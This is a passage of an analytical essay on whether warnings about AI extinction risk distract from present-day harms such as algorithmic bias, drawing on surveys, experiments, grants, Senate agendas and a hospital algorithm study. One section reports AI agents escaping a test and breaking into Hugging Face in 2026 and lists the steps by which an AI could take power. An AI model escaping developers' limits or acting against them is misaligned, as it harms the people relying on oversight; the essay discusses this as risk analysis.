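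A narrow rule on powerful models can hurt people who are fighting bias if lawmakers accept it as a substitute for the rule those people needed, or if it strengthens the companies they want to restrain, but it doesn't hurt them by itself. Biden's order dealt with civil rights separately, which is some evidence that rules aimed at powerful models can coexist with others. But a president can add a section to an order far more easily than a senator can add one to a bill.

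### Which premise each critic relies on

| Critic | What catastrophic risk displaces | Premise that carries most weight |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* (2023) | Serious discussion of actual risks | Speculation |
| Whittaker (2023) | Attention to corporate control | Speculation |
| Gebru (2022) | Research on less harmful kinds of AI | Displacement |
| Buolamwini (2023) | Resources and legislative attention | Displacement |
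| Raji (2023) | Rules suited to the AI people use now | Displacement |
| Venkatasubramanian (2023) | Congress's one opportunity to legislate | Scarcity |
| AlgorithmWatch (2025) | Funding and political priority | Displacement |

Most of these critics assume scarcity, and only Venkatasubramanian gives a reason to believe in it. He also called the movement's focus "speculative science fiction" and asked what its claims rested on, how likely they were to come true and how certain anyone was. These are good questions, but his point about Congress would hold even if all of them had convincing answers.

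AlgorithmWatch partly replaces the premise that catastrophic risk is speculative with an objection to letting an enormous number of future lives outweigh everything else. It accepts that long-term risks deserve serious attention, and it thinks research on those risks and work on accountability could in theory inform each other. But it argues that under this weighting a violation of someone's rights can never count for much, and concludes that "one framework is designed to override the other".

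That criticism is fair when applied to the most extreme longtermist calculations, including those that count trillions of future people, but it describes the movement's spending less well. Coefficient Giving gives more to global health than it would if it let extinction override every other concern.

### Whether people can work on both

RAND spokesman Jeffrey Hiday responded to the charge by telling Politico that analysts "can, and should" discuss catastrophic risks while they consider AI's other effects. But Marek Posard, a military sociologist at RAND, said the debate between effective altruists and people who want AI to advance as fast as possible was a distraction for AI policy, and told VentureBeat that "there are very real problems today".

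Hiday's answer works for research, where an institute with more money can hire a second team without taking anything from the team studying bias. It does little to answer Venkatasubramanian, because if senators have time for only one AI bill, more analysts will give them better advice about that bill but won't give them time for another.

Swoboda and colleagues examine the distraction argument more closely. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, so they are not all neutral observers. They list four effects that critics attribute to talk of existential risk:

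- it increases hype and investment
- it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation
- it helps companies turn public discussion towards the future
- it leads politicians to propose laws about future systems.

For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from current harms. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction does. Executives have a loud voice in AI policy, as they did in tobacco and energy policy, where they usually played risks down.

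They note that Newsom signed bills about deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, and that Biden's order covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as dangerous models. They conclude that the distraction claims are largely unsupported, though they concede there may be "some" distraction. For example, a developer worried about bias might remove prejudiced material from its training data, which someone worried about existential risk might consider ineffective.

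They are persuasive about investment. Their political examples are weaker evidence, because a governor signing bills and a president issuing an order don't face the bottleneck that Venkatasubramanian described. They also rely on signs that concern about present-day harms has held steady or grown, but it might have grown faster without the warnings about extinction. To rule that out, researchers need a comparison, such as an experiment in which only some people read the warnings.

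Attention to one AI harm may also increase attention to others. A senator who calls a hearing because of extinction risk may also hear from civil rights lawyers, and will need staff who understand how the systems work. Raji herself attended the Senate's AI forum in September 2023. The Senate would not have held the forum if it had no interest in AI, though her invitation doesn't show that senators followed her advice.

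Work on present-day harms and catastrophic risks can also overlap. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that solving AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Price cites the researchers Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh's point that decisions about a technology today can limit later choices. A regulator that learns to inspect hiring software will have some of the staff and legal powers needed to inspect more dangerous systems. This overlap helps reduce present-day harms only if lawmakers design the regulator for both purposes.

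Companies can use the distraction argument too. Nick Clegg, while president of global affairs at Meta, said that current problems deserved everyone's full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions about AI. Clegg's and Uuk's jobs are reasons to check their claims, but don't make either man wrong.

### How likely a catastrophe has to be

Most of the dispute is about the size of the risk, because few people would call it a distraction if everyone agreed that AI had a 10% chance of killing humanity within thirty years, and few would want hearings about it if everyone put the chance at one in a trillion. Price criticises *Nature* on this point. His rule is that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

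Price illustrates it with the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers at Thiokol, a supplier, predicted that rubber seals in the booster rockets could fail in cold weather, and argued for hours against the launch. Officials at NASA, the US space agency, objected to the engineers' advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. The shuttle exploded on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of one in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

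Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI. He counts roughly three serious accidents a year among 100,000 flights a day, or about one in every 10 million flights. By that standard, any greater chance of AI wiping out humanity would be too high. He thinks *Nature* could not possibly have had the expertise to rule out a risk above that limit, especially when some leading AI scientists took the danger seriously.

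Price is right that the editors were overconfident. It is harder to get from his rule to a priority. With 8 billion people alive, the expected loss of life is

*8,000,000,000 × 0.0000001 = 800 people*

for a chance of one in 10 million, compared with 80 million people for a chance of 1%. A danger that only just reaches Price's limit would rank below many ordinary causes of death. His rule tells a government when to stop ignoring a risk, but the government still needs a rough estimate of the probability to decide how many hearings the risk deserves.

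He also argues that people who want to set the danger aside should bear the burden of proof. An emergency room, for example, accepts many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is so much worse, though false alarms do take up beds. If Congress really has one chance to legislate, a false alarm about extinction could leave millions of people without protection from biased decisions. That harm is far smaller than extinction, but it may still matter when weighed against a one-in-10-million chance of extinction.

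Price considers the objection that his rule would let anyone block anything by imagining a large enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. He replies that people should rely on experts, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". AlgorithmWatch distrusts those probabilities because researchers get them by polling people about events that have never happened. Price responds that NASA had no large trials to draw on either, and that risk managers often have to work with contested estimates.

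Both sides have a point, as the space shuttle shows. Two groups within NASA gave estimates of its failure risk that differed a thousandfold, even though it had already flown, and the higher estimate was closer to the truth. Uncertainty that large is a poor reason to ignore a warning, but it is also a poor basis for telling a senator that extinction risk deserves a precise share of hearings, such as nine in ten.

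### Who sets the priorities

The distraction argument rests on a causal claim, which evidence could refute. Even if researchers showed that warnings about extinction had not reduced the attention, money or legislation devoted to present-day harms, critics could still object that a few wealthy donors had helped decide which dangers Washington's experts would study.

Some complaints are about who takes part in the debate, and RAND does not answer them by studying two subjects at once. Whittaker told Context in 2023 that meaningful regulation would come from "the people who are most at risk of harm" making demands. Swoboda and colleagues report that *Nature*'s editors complained that a narrow group of executives and technologists was dominating the debate and excluding other views. Venkatasubramanian worried that lawmakers might not know about their advisers' connections, saying, "It's all kind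 of hidden."

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the foundation also funded many people who did not particularly share its concerns about catastrophe. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, told VentureBeat that officials had been tracking AI's risks long before effective altruists arrived, and that anyone who thought they were "being duped" was wrong. Both replies make donors' control look looser, but neither shows that people already harmed by AI, such as those denied a loan by a faulty system, have more influence.

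An unrepresentative group can still be right about a danger, as the *Challenger* engineers were. The complaint also applies to any foundation that pays for policy work, including those that support research on bias. And if AI could kill everyone, everyone is among the people most at risk, so Whittaker's principle supports giving the public a bigger role in decisions about advanced AI rather than dropping the subject.

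### "Speculative" after the 2026 incidents

Critics have used the word for several different things. *Let's focus on AI's tangible risks*, an article by AI researchers in The Conversation, applied it to AI with general abilities, and even more to AI that outperforms humans at every task. Whittaker dismissed "war-game hypotheticals" and pointed out that people could still unplug the servers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future*, in Tech Policy Press, objected that the existential threat is "ultimately unfalsifiable" because nobody can disprove something that hasn't happened yet.

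Some kinds of AI misuse were already more than speculative. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which scientists used an AI system designed to find medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. The system did the design work, though someone would still have had to make the chemicals.

Critics also can no longer call loss of control entirely speculative, because OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. To take power from people, an AI system would have to escape its developers' limits, act against their wishes in the outside world, gather resources and then resist every attempt to stop it. The agents did the first two on a small scale. Nothing in the incident shows that they could have done the rest, let alone killed anyone, so extinction remains a forecast.

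The incident also weakens the charge that nobody can test such warnings. Safety researchers had predicted that more capable systems would get around their restrictions. If more capable systems had reliably stayed within those restrictions, that would have counted against the prediction.

It is unclear whether the critics have changed their minds. The five individual critics in the table took their positions in 2022 and 2023, and AlgorithmWatch published its paper ten months before the break-in, so none of them was responding to it. A note in Scientific American's *Stories by Timnit Gebru* describes her forthcoming book as arguing for a technological future that does not serve only industry and government. That fits her earlier views, but the note does not mention the agents.

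Some of their arguments would need more revision than others. *Nature*'s contrast between "fearmongering" and "actual risks" looks weaker after July 2026, as do Whittaker's doubts about runaway machines. Her warning about corporate power arguably looks stronger, since a company's own agents did the damage. AlgorithmWatch's objection to setting priorities by huge hypothetical numbers is unaffected. Venkatasubramanian has more reason to worry than before, because if Congress has time to pass only one AI law, the bills members introduced after the break-in make it less likely that the law will be about bias.

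## What surveys and other measurements show about distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 participants, only some of whom read warnings about extinction. They found no consistent sign that the warnings made people care less about present-day harms, although one result favours the critics. The experiments test the claim that such warnings distract the public. There is less evidence on whether money and Congress's time are diverted, and it comes mostly from grant records and Senate agendas.

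### Three experiments with news headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, compared four groups in each experiment. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be similar across groups.

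All the participants came from Prolific, an online survey panel, and nobody took part twice.

| Study | Date | Participants | Main ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Capability (1 to 5) |
| 2 | 21 May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood and impact (1 to 10) |
| 3 | 13 June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | Capability (both scales), likelihood and impact (1 to 10) |

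For capability, participants rated how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this question mixed two things, so they added separate questions about the likelihood of the problem occurring within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it did.

In Study 3, people rated immediate harms well above existential ones for both capability and likelihood, and about the same for impact. The extinction headlines did have an effect. They raised the rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. The distraction argument predicts that the same headlines would lower the ratings of immediate harms, which changed as follows:

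| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | P value | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
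| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. But Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, or written them down before collecting the data. If none were true, about three or four would still pass that test by luck (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5). An adjusted P value allows for the number of tests. The simplest method multiplies each P value by that number. Study 2 had 27 hypotheses, so 0.002 would become 0.054. Other methods raise P values by less.

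Six of the seven changes are increases, but only the increase in Study 1 remains convincing after adjustment. The headlines may have made people slightly more worried about immediate harms, but mostly made no clear difference.

The exception is the 0.42-point fall in Study 2, which critics would have expected. Bremmer and the BMJ essay both predicted that ordinary harms would look trivial beside the end of the world, and the impact question comes closest to measuring that. The adjusted P value misses the usual cut-off by 0.001, but the cut-off is a convention, so missing it so narrowly is a poor reason to ignore the result.

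A better reason for doubt is that the fall did not reappear in Study 3, which had more participants. Study 3's coefficient and P value imply a 95% interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which excludes a fall as large as 0.42. But the studies differed. Half the people in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen immediate harm instead of all of them. The plain average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points, and experiments of this size could easily miss an effect that small.

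The paper's title therefore states its conclusion a little too confidently. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes said more carefully that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

### What the experiments leave out

The participants read five headlines once, while someone who follows the news may see such warnings for years. They were also volunteers on an online panel. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the sample by ideology and gender, but it may still differ from the public in other ways.

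Longer exposure can change people's minds a great deal. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a discussion at Harvard of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Afterwards, the median participant thought unimpeded AI development had a 70% chance of causing extinction or severe disempowerment. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. But the participants had chosen to attend. The survey also asked only about existential risk, so it doesn't show whether they became more or less worried about present-day harms such as biased hiring tools.

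The bigger limitation is that Hoes and Gilardi tested for distraction with ratings. Someone can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but a senator with time for one bill has to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings and petition signatures, but did not use them for this test.

People can rank risks differently when they choose the most worrying ones than when they rate severity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated the severity of risks in their own fields. Each expert then chose from a list of 24 risks the three that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The risk of overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked twentieth for severity but eighth among the top concerns. Part of the gap may be due to experts choosing risks outside their own fields.

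The experts did not agree on a priority either. If they had picked at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5% of the lists. Weapons and cyberattacks appeared on the most lists, at 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. Two of those three are close to what Whittaker and other critics of the focus on extinction have warned about.

### Which warnings move people

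*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans on which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The survey used 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, and in each one picked the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times across the whole sample, usually alongside a different set of messages.

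Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

If catastrophe "sells too well", as the BMJ essay claimed, warnings about extinction should have done much better than this. The researchers also had no obvious reason to want those warnings to fail, because they regard existential risk as serious. They recommend talking about jobs and children partly because that could build public demand for rules that reduce existential risk.

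Still, the ranking only partly favors present-day harms. Weapons of mass destruction, a theme that also concerns catastrophic risk, ranked above inequality and mental health. Much of the worry about jobs is about the future. The six themes did not include bias or copyright, and the closest one, inequality, did badly. Campaigners against biased hiring tools might find it as hard to get the public's attention as people warning about extinction.

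A campaign can also warn about both present-day harms and catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August 2026, in which participants recorded their reactions to messages about AI. The account that worked with both conservatives and liberals started with current problems, such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then moved on to the Hugging Face break-in and ended with the threat of catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to represent the country, but these give some reason to think that worry about one kind of harm can lead people to worry about another.

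### News coverage and internet searches

Critics have also said that the press gives too much space to doomsday scenarios. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined coverage by English-language news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They found 16,312 articles that mentioned at least one negative effect of AI, and counted the share that mentioned each type. One article could mention several types.

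| Type of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy, bias and copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as overreliance and damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive or violent material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13% of the articles, nearly twice the share that mentioned existential risk. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% versus 6.8%).

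These figures are approximate. The researchers could not retrieve about three-quarters of the articles they wanted because of paywalls and missing pages. They used an AI model, GPT-4o, to sort the rest, and about 15% of the 1,060 decisions they checked were plainly wrong. The count also gives a front-page story and a passing mention equal weight, and it averages over almost three years, so it could obscure a few months in the spring of 2023 when coverage of extinction displaced coverage of other subjects.

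A researcher in AI governance published an analysis online in late 2023 that focused on those months. He disclosed that he was closer to the safety side of the dispute than to the ethics side. His five kinds of evidence were Google searches, Twitter followers, grants, new policies and a comparison with environmentalism.

For the search data, he used a simple causal model in which general interest in AI affects searches for both existential risk and other AI topics, and interest in existential risk can also affect searches for the other topics. After adjusting for general interest, he treated any remaining link between existential risk and another topic as causal. This works only if nothing else influences both.

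He measured the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much searches for a topic usually vary. An increase of 0.3 would take a topic from its middle level to about the 62nd percentile. Five of the 14 results were:

| Search topic | Effect of a one-unit rise in interest in existential risk | 95% interval | Actual change after spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
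| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 | +0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender, a linguist and AI critic | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |

The copyright result supports the critics most. But he cautioned that the search term was too broad to reveal much, since people look up copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. The model could also give a misleading result if, for example, a big copyright lawsuit happened to make the news when extinction wasn't in it. AI ethics was the only other topic with a clearly negative effect, and searches for both topics rose strongly over the period as a whole. For most of the 14 topics, he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero.

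He admitted that his model probably left out some influences, and called the evidence weak. The follower counts are even weaker evidence. Whittaker, Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan all gained followers sharply during or soon after the wave of warnings, which shows that the warnings didn't drown them out. But people may have followed them to read their side of the argument about extinction, rather than out of interest in biased algorithms.

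The comparison with environmentalism does little to show whether concern about one problem distracts from another. Climate change gets far more attention than air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, but rich countries had mostly brought air pollution under control before they began to worry about the climate.

### Polls after the 2026 warnings

In September 2026, Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and Trump's reply were all in the news within days of each other, and the public heard far more about extinction than people could in any experiment. If such warnings make people forget about everyday harms, polls from that month should show it.

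Surveys don't clearly show that concern about AI threatening human survival distracts people from present-day harms. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. The sample was 1,277 people, so the three-point rise could easily be chance, but there was no sign of a fall.

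Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71% of adults in June 2026 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about AI ending humanity also grew among liberals, from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, but stayed almost level among conservatives, at 45% and then 44%. Liberals are therefore now the group in which to test whether worry about extinction displaces other concerns.

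When asked to choose, 52% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting by themselves. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a survey from mid-September, found the same order. Neither result clearly shows that people worry more about present-day harms, because human misuse also includes using AI to build a biological weapon.

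Another weakness of the polls as a test of distraction is that their questions are about jobs or harm in general, so they could miss a drop in concern about biased decisions. There is also no control group, because everyone could hear the September warnings.

Even perfect polls would be little guide to what Congress does. Trippenbach and colleagues found in a separate survey of five countries that people ranked AI well below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. They point to research showing that when the public cares little about an issue, officials and organised groups mostly decide the policy. Critics of EA-linked funding were worried about those groups.

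### Grants to AI ethics groups

If money for AI safety came at the expense of work on present-day harms, organisations doing that work should have found it harder to raise funds after the spring of 2023. The Ford and MacArthur foundations are two of their main supporters. The researcher who analysed the Google searches also listed the two foundations' grants to three groups: Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League, Gebru's institute DAIR, and AI for the People. Added up by the year of the award, they come to:

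| Recipient | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57m | $1.83m |
| AI for the People | $0.50m | $0.35m |
| DAIR | $2.00m | $1.10m |
| Total | $3.07m | $3.28m |

The total hardly changed, although the League received more and the other two less. Most of the grants run for several years, so a fall in one year's awards doesn't mean that a group had less to spend. Foundations also take months to approve a grant, so Ford's two awards of August 2023 may have been well under way before most people had heard of extinction risk from AI.

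On 1 November 2023, ten American foundations announced that they would spend over $200 million on AI's present-day harms, but did not say how quickly. The sum is less than the $330 million Open Philanthropy had already spent on future AI models, but far more than the grants in the table. The pledge is hard to reconcile with a general loss of interest among donors.

None of this rules out a smaller effect. Enthusiasm for AI was booming, and these groups might have grown faster without competition from AI safety. Three organisations are too few to represent a whole field. The more plausible complaint about resources was that talented students went into safety research instead of work on fairness, and grants can't show whether that happened.

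### What senators spent their time on

Narayanan, one of the critics whose following grew in 2023, had once made the distraction argument. When Hoes and Gilardi published their results, he wrote that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished distraction in individual opinion, which they had tested, from distraction among the coalitions that lobby for policy. He thought the coalitions hadn't been distracted either, because since Biden's order the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other's work despite being reluctant to cooperate. His view carries some weight because he was arguing against his earlier position, but it is a judgement rather than a measured result.

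The Senate's agenda is easier to count. Between September and December 2023, Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young held nine closed meetings called AI Insight Forums, where senators heard from executives, researchers and campaigners. The opening forum was about AI in general. The other eight covered:

- innovation
- the workforce
- high-impact uses, such as hiring, lending and health care
- elections and democracy
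- privacy and liability
- transparency, intellectual property and copyright
- long-term risk, under the title "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios"
- national security.

Only one of the eight was mainly about catastrophic risk, and five were mainly about present-day harms, if effects on jobs are included. Bias and copyright were both on the agenda. Members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills on other subjects that year, including privacy, workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference.

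This is evidence against the claim that talk of extinction had taken over lawmakers' time. It is weaker evidence about influence, since a senator may remember one frightening session better than five dull ones, as Romney's remark about Alstott's testimony suggests. By contrast, the organisers of Britain's AI Safety Summit that November devoted three of its four round tables on risk to subjects related to extinction, and combined democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness in the fourth. They said other bodies were better placed to deal with AI's wider social harms, which is a reasonable division of labour if those bodies do deal with them.

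The four senators published their conclusions in May 2024 as a roadmap for AI policy. Their largest concrete request was for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development outside defence. On discrimination, they said that existing civil rights and consumer protection laws should apply to AI, and asked committees to look for gaps. They encouraged testing of powerful models and asked for more work on how to judge the risks, but did not propose licensing.

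Civil society groups were angry about it. In a "shadow report", the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, and others accused the senators of putting the industry's interests ahead of the public's. They objected that after months of hearing about harms, the senators had offered a lot of money for innovation and very few enforceable protections.

Their complaint fits Whittaker's warning about corporate power better than it fits the distraction argument. If concern about catastrophic risk had displaced concern about bias, the roadmap should have contained strong rules on frontier models and weak ones on discrimination. The senators proposed weak measures on both and were most specific about funding the technology. They may have been more willing to discuss bias than to regulate it, regardless of what they heard about extinction.

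The roadmap isn't a test of Venkatasubramanian's prediction about a single chance to legislate, because it was a list of suggestions and the senators didn't have to give up one subject to win votes for another.

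## What happened to federal policy on AI bias

The senators' 2024 roadmap left discrimination by AI mostly to existing civil rights law. Such discrimination can be hard to notice, even for the people responsible for it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses.

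### How an accurate prediction became a biased decision

The program gave each patient a risk score. Patients in the top 3% qualified automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider others in the top 45%. The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at one large hospital and found that Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help. At the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, while White patients with the same score had 3.8.

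The program did not use race. Its developer wanted to find the people with the greatest medical needs, but trained it to predict each patient's costs for the following year, which are easy to measure from insurance claims. Sicker people usually cost more, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All of them had insurance, so the researchers suggested other causes, including trouble getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and doctors' own prejudices. The program correctly predicted the lower costs, and the hospital treated them as a sign of lower need.

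An auditor could find the bias only by comparing the scores with how ill patients were. Checking the cost predictions alone would have revealed almost nothing wrong. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

To estimate how many Black patients were missing out, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

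They also trained three new programs in the same way, changing only what each one predicted:

| What the program predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

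Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share, but the program then found fewer of the most expensive patients.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the target to a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. Smith wrote that dropping cost as the measure of need eliminated the bias and helped hospitals deliver better care. The study supports a weaker claim, because some bias remained and the manufacturer had not yet put the new version into use.

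### Protections from 2022 to 2024

In October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the White House published principles for preventing this kind of harm. *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer, 2022) lists five protections: safe and effective systems, freedom from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. The three officials had spent a year consulting the public. One of their examples was Black patients who missed out on kidney transplants after an AI system underestimated their risk of disease.

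The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) defines algorithmic discrimination as "unjustified different treatment or impacts" that disfavour people because of race, sex, age or another protected trait. This definition covers both kinds of discrimination in American law. Disparate treatment means deliberately treating people differently, as when an employer refuses to hire anyone over 55. Disparate impact, as in the hospital program, means using a rule that looks neutral but hurts one group more than others, without a good enough reason.

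The Blueprint recommended that developers test for disparities before and after releasing a system, and publish the results where possible. But companies could ignore the Blueprint, which the Washington Examiner's *White House unveils artificial intelligence ‘Bill of Rights’* described as opt-in.

Federal agencies did have laws they could enforce. In April 2023, the month Alstott circulated his licensing plan, the heads of three agencies and of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division promised to use those laws against biased automated systems. Chopra, Clarke and colleagues, in *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*, gave examples of what this meant:

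- A lender cannot excuse a violation of consumer finance law by arguing that its software is too complex to explain.
- Landlords' screening software has to comply with the Fair Housing Act.
- The Federal Trade Commission had made companies destroy algorithms trained on data they should not have collected.

The statement created no new rights or duties. Its value depended on the cases the agencies then brought.

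In the summer of 2023, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) settled a lawsuit that Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Settles First-of-Its-Kind AI Bias in Hiring Lawsuit* (2023) described as the agency's first over AI discrimination in hiring. According to the EEOC (2022), the tutoring company iTutorGroup had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company agreed to pay $365,000 to the more than 200 rejected applicants, an average of at most about $1,800 each.

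This case was technically simple. Someone had allegedly written an age limit into the software, so the EEOC did not need to show how a model trained on past data disadvantaged a group. A case like the hospital's would have been much harder to bring, because no patient could have seen the bias in a single score.

Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (October 2023) also dealt with bias at some length. He called for holding AI developers and users "accountable to standards that protect against unlawful discrimination and abuse". In Section 7, he told the attorney general to coordinate enforcement of civil rights law and addressed discrimination in federal benefits. In March 2024 the White House budget office gave agencies until December to adopt safeguards for AI that affected people's rights, including checks for discrimination. An agency that didn't comply had to stop using the system unless it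 had a waiver or an extension.

This work continued until Biden's last months in office. Shortly before the order's first anniversary, the Justice Department held its fourth meeting on AI for federal civil rights offices. But the Blueprint, the agencies' statement and the budget office's guidance gave private companies no new legal duties.

### The reversal

Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump ordered officials to review everything agencies had done under it (the new order is reproduced by CustomsMobile). The budget office replaced its guidance in April 2025. The new version still required agencies to assess high-impact uses of AI but dropped much of the earlier language on discrimination.

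That same month Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules in every field, not just AI. He argued that the rules push employers to consider race to make their numbers look right, and that this is itself unfair to individuals. He could not repeal the rules by himself because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so rejected applicants can still sue. But an applicant sees only one rejection, while an agency can demand a company's records and compare thousands.

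The order withdrew federal enforcement against unintentional discrimination, the kind that trained models are most likely to produce. It did not affect cases like iTutorGroup's, because an explicit age limit is disparate treatment, or intentional discrimination.

In July 2025 Trump signed a further order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", covering the language models that agencies buy. Smith quoted its requirement that the models "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". The Leadership Conference (2025), a civil rights coalition, replied that "there is no such thing as woke AI", only AI that discriminates and AI that works.

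The administration did have a real example of a bad fix for bias. Sacks pointed to a Google image generator that had produced a Black George Washington and racially diverse Nazis, and Smith agreed that Google had got it wrong. The corrected hospital program, by contrast, still ignored race, and it treated Black patients better because it measured illness more accurately. A government that wanted objective AI would have good reason to require that correction.

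### The March 2026 framework

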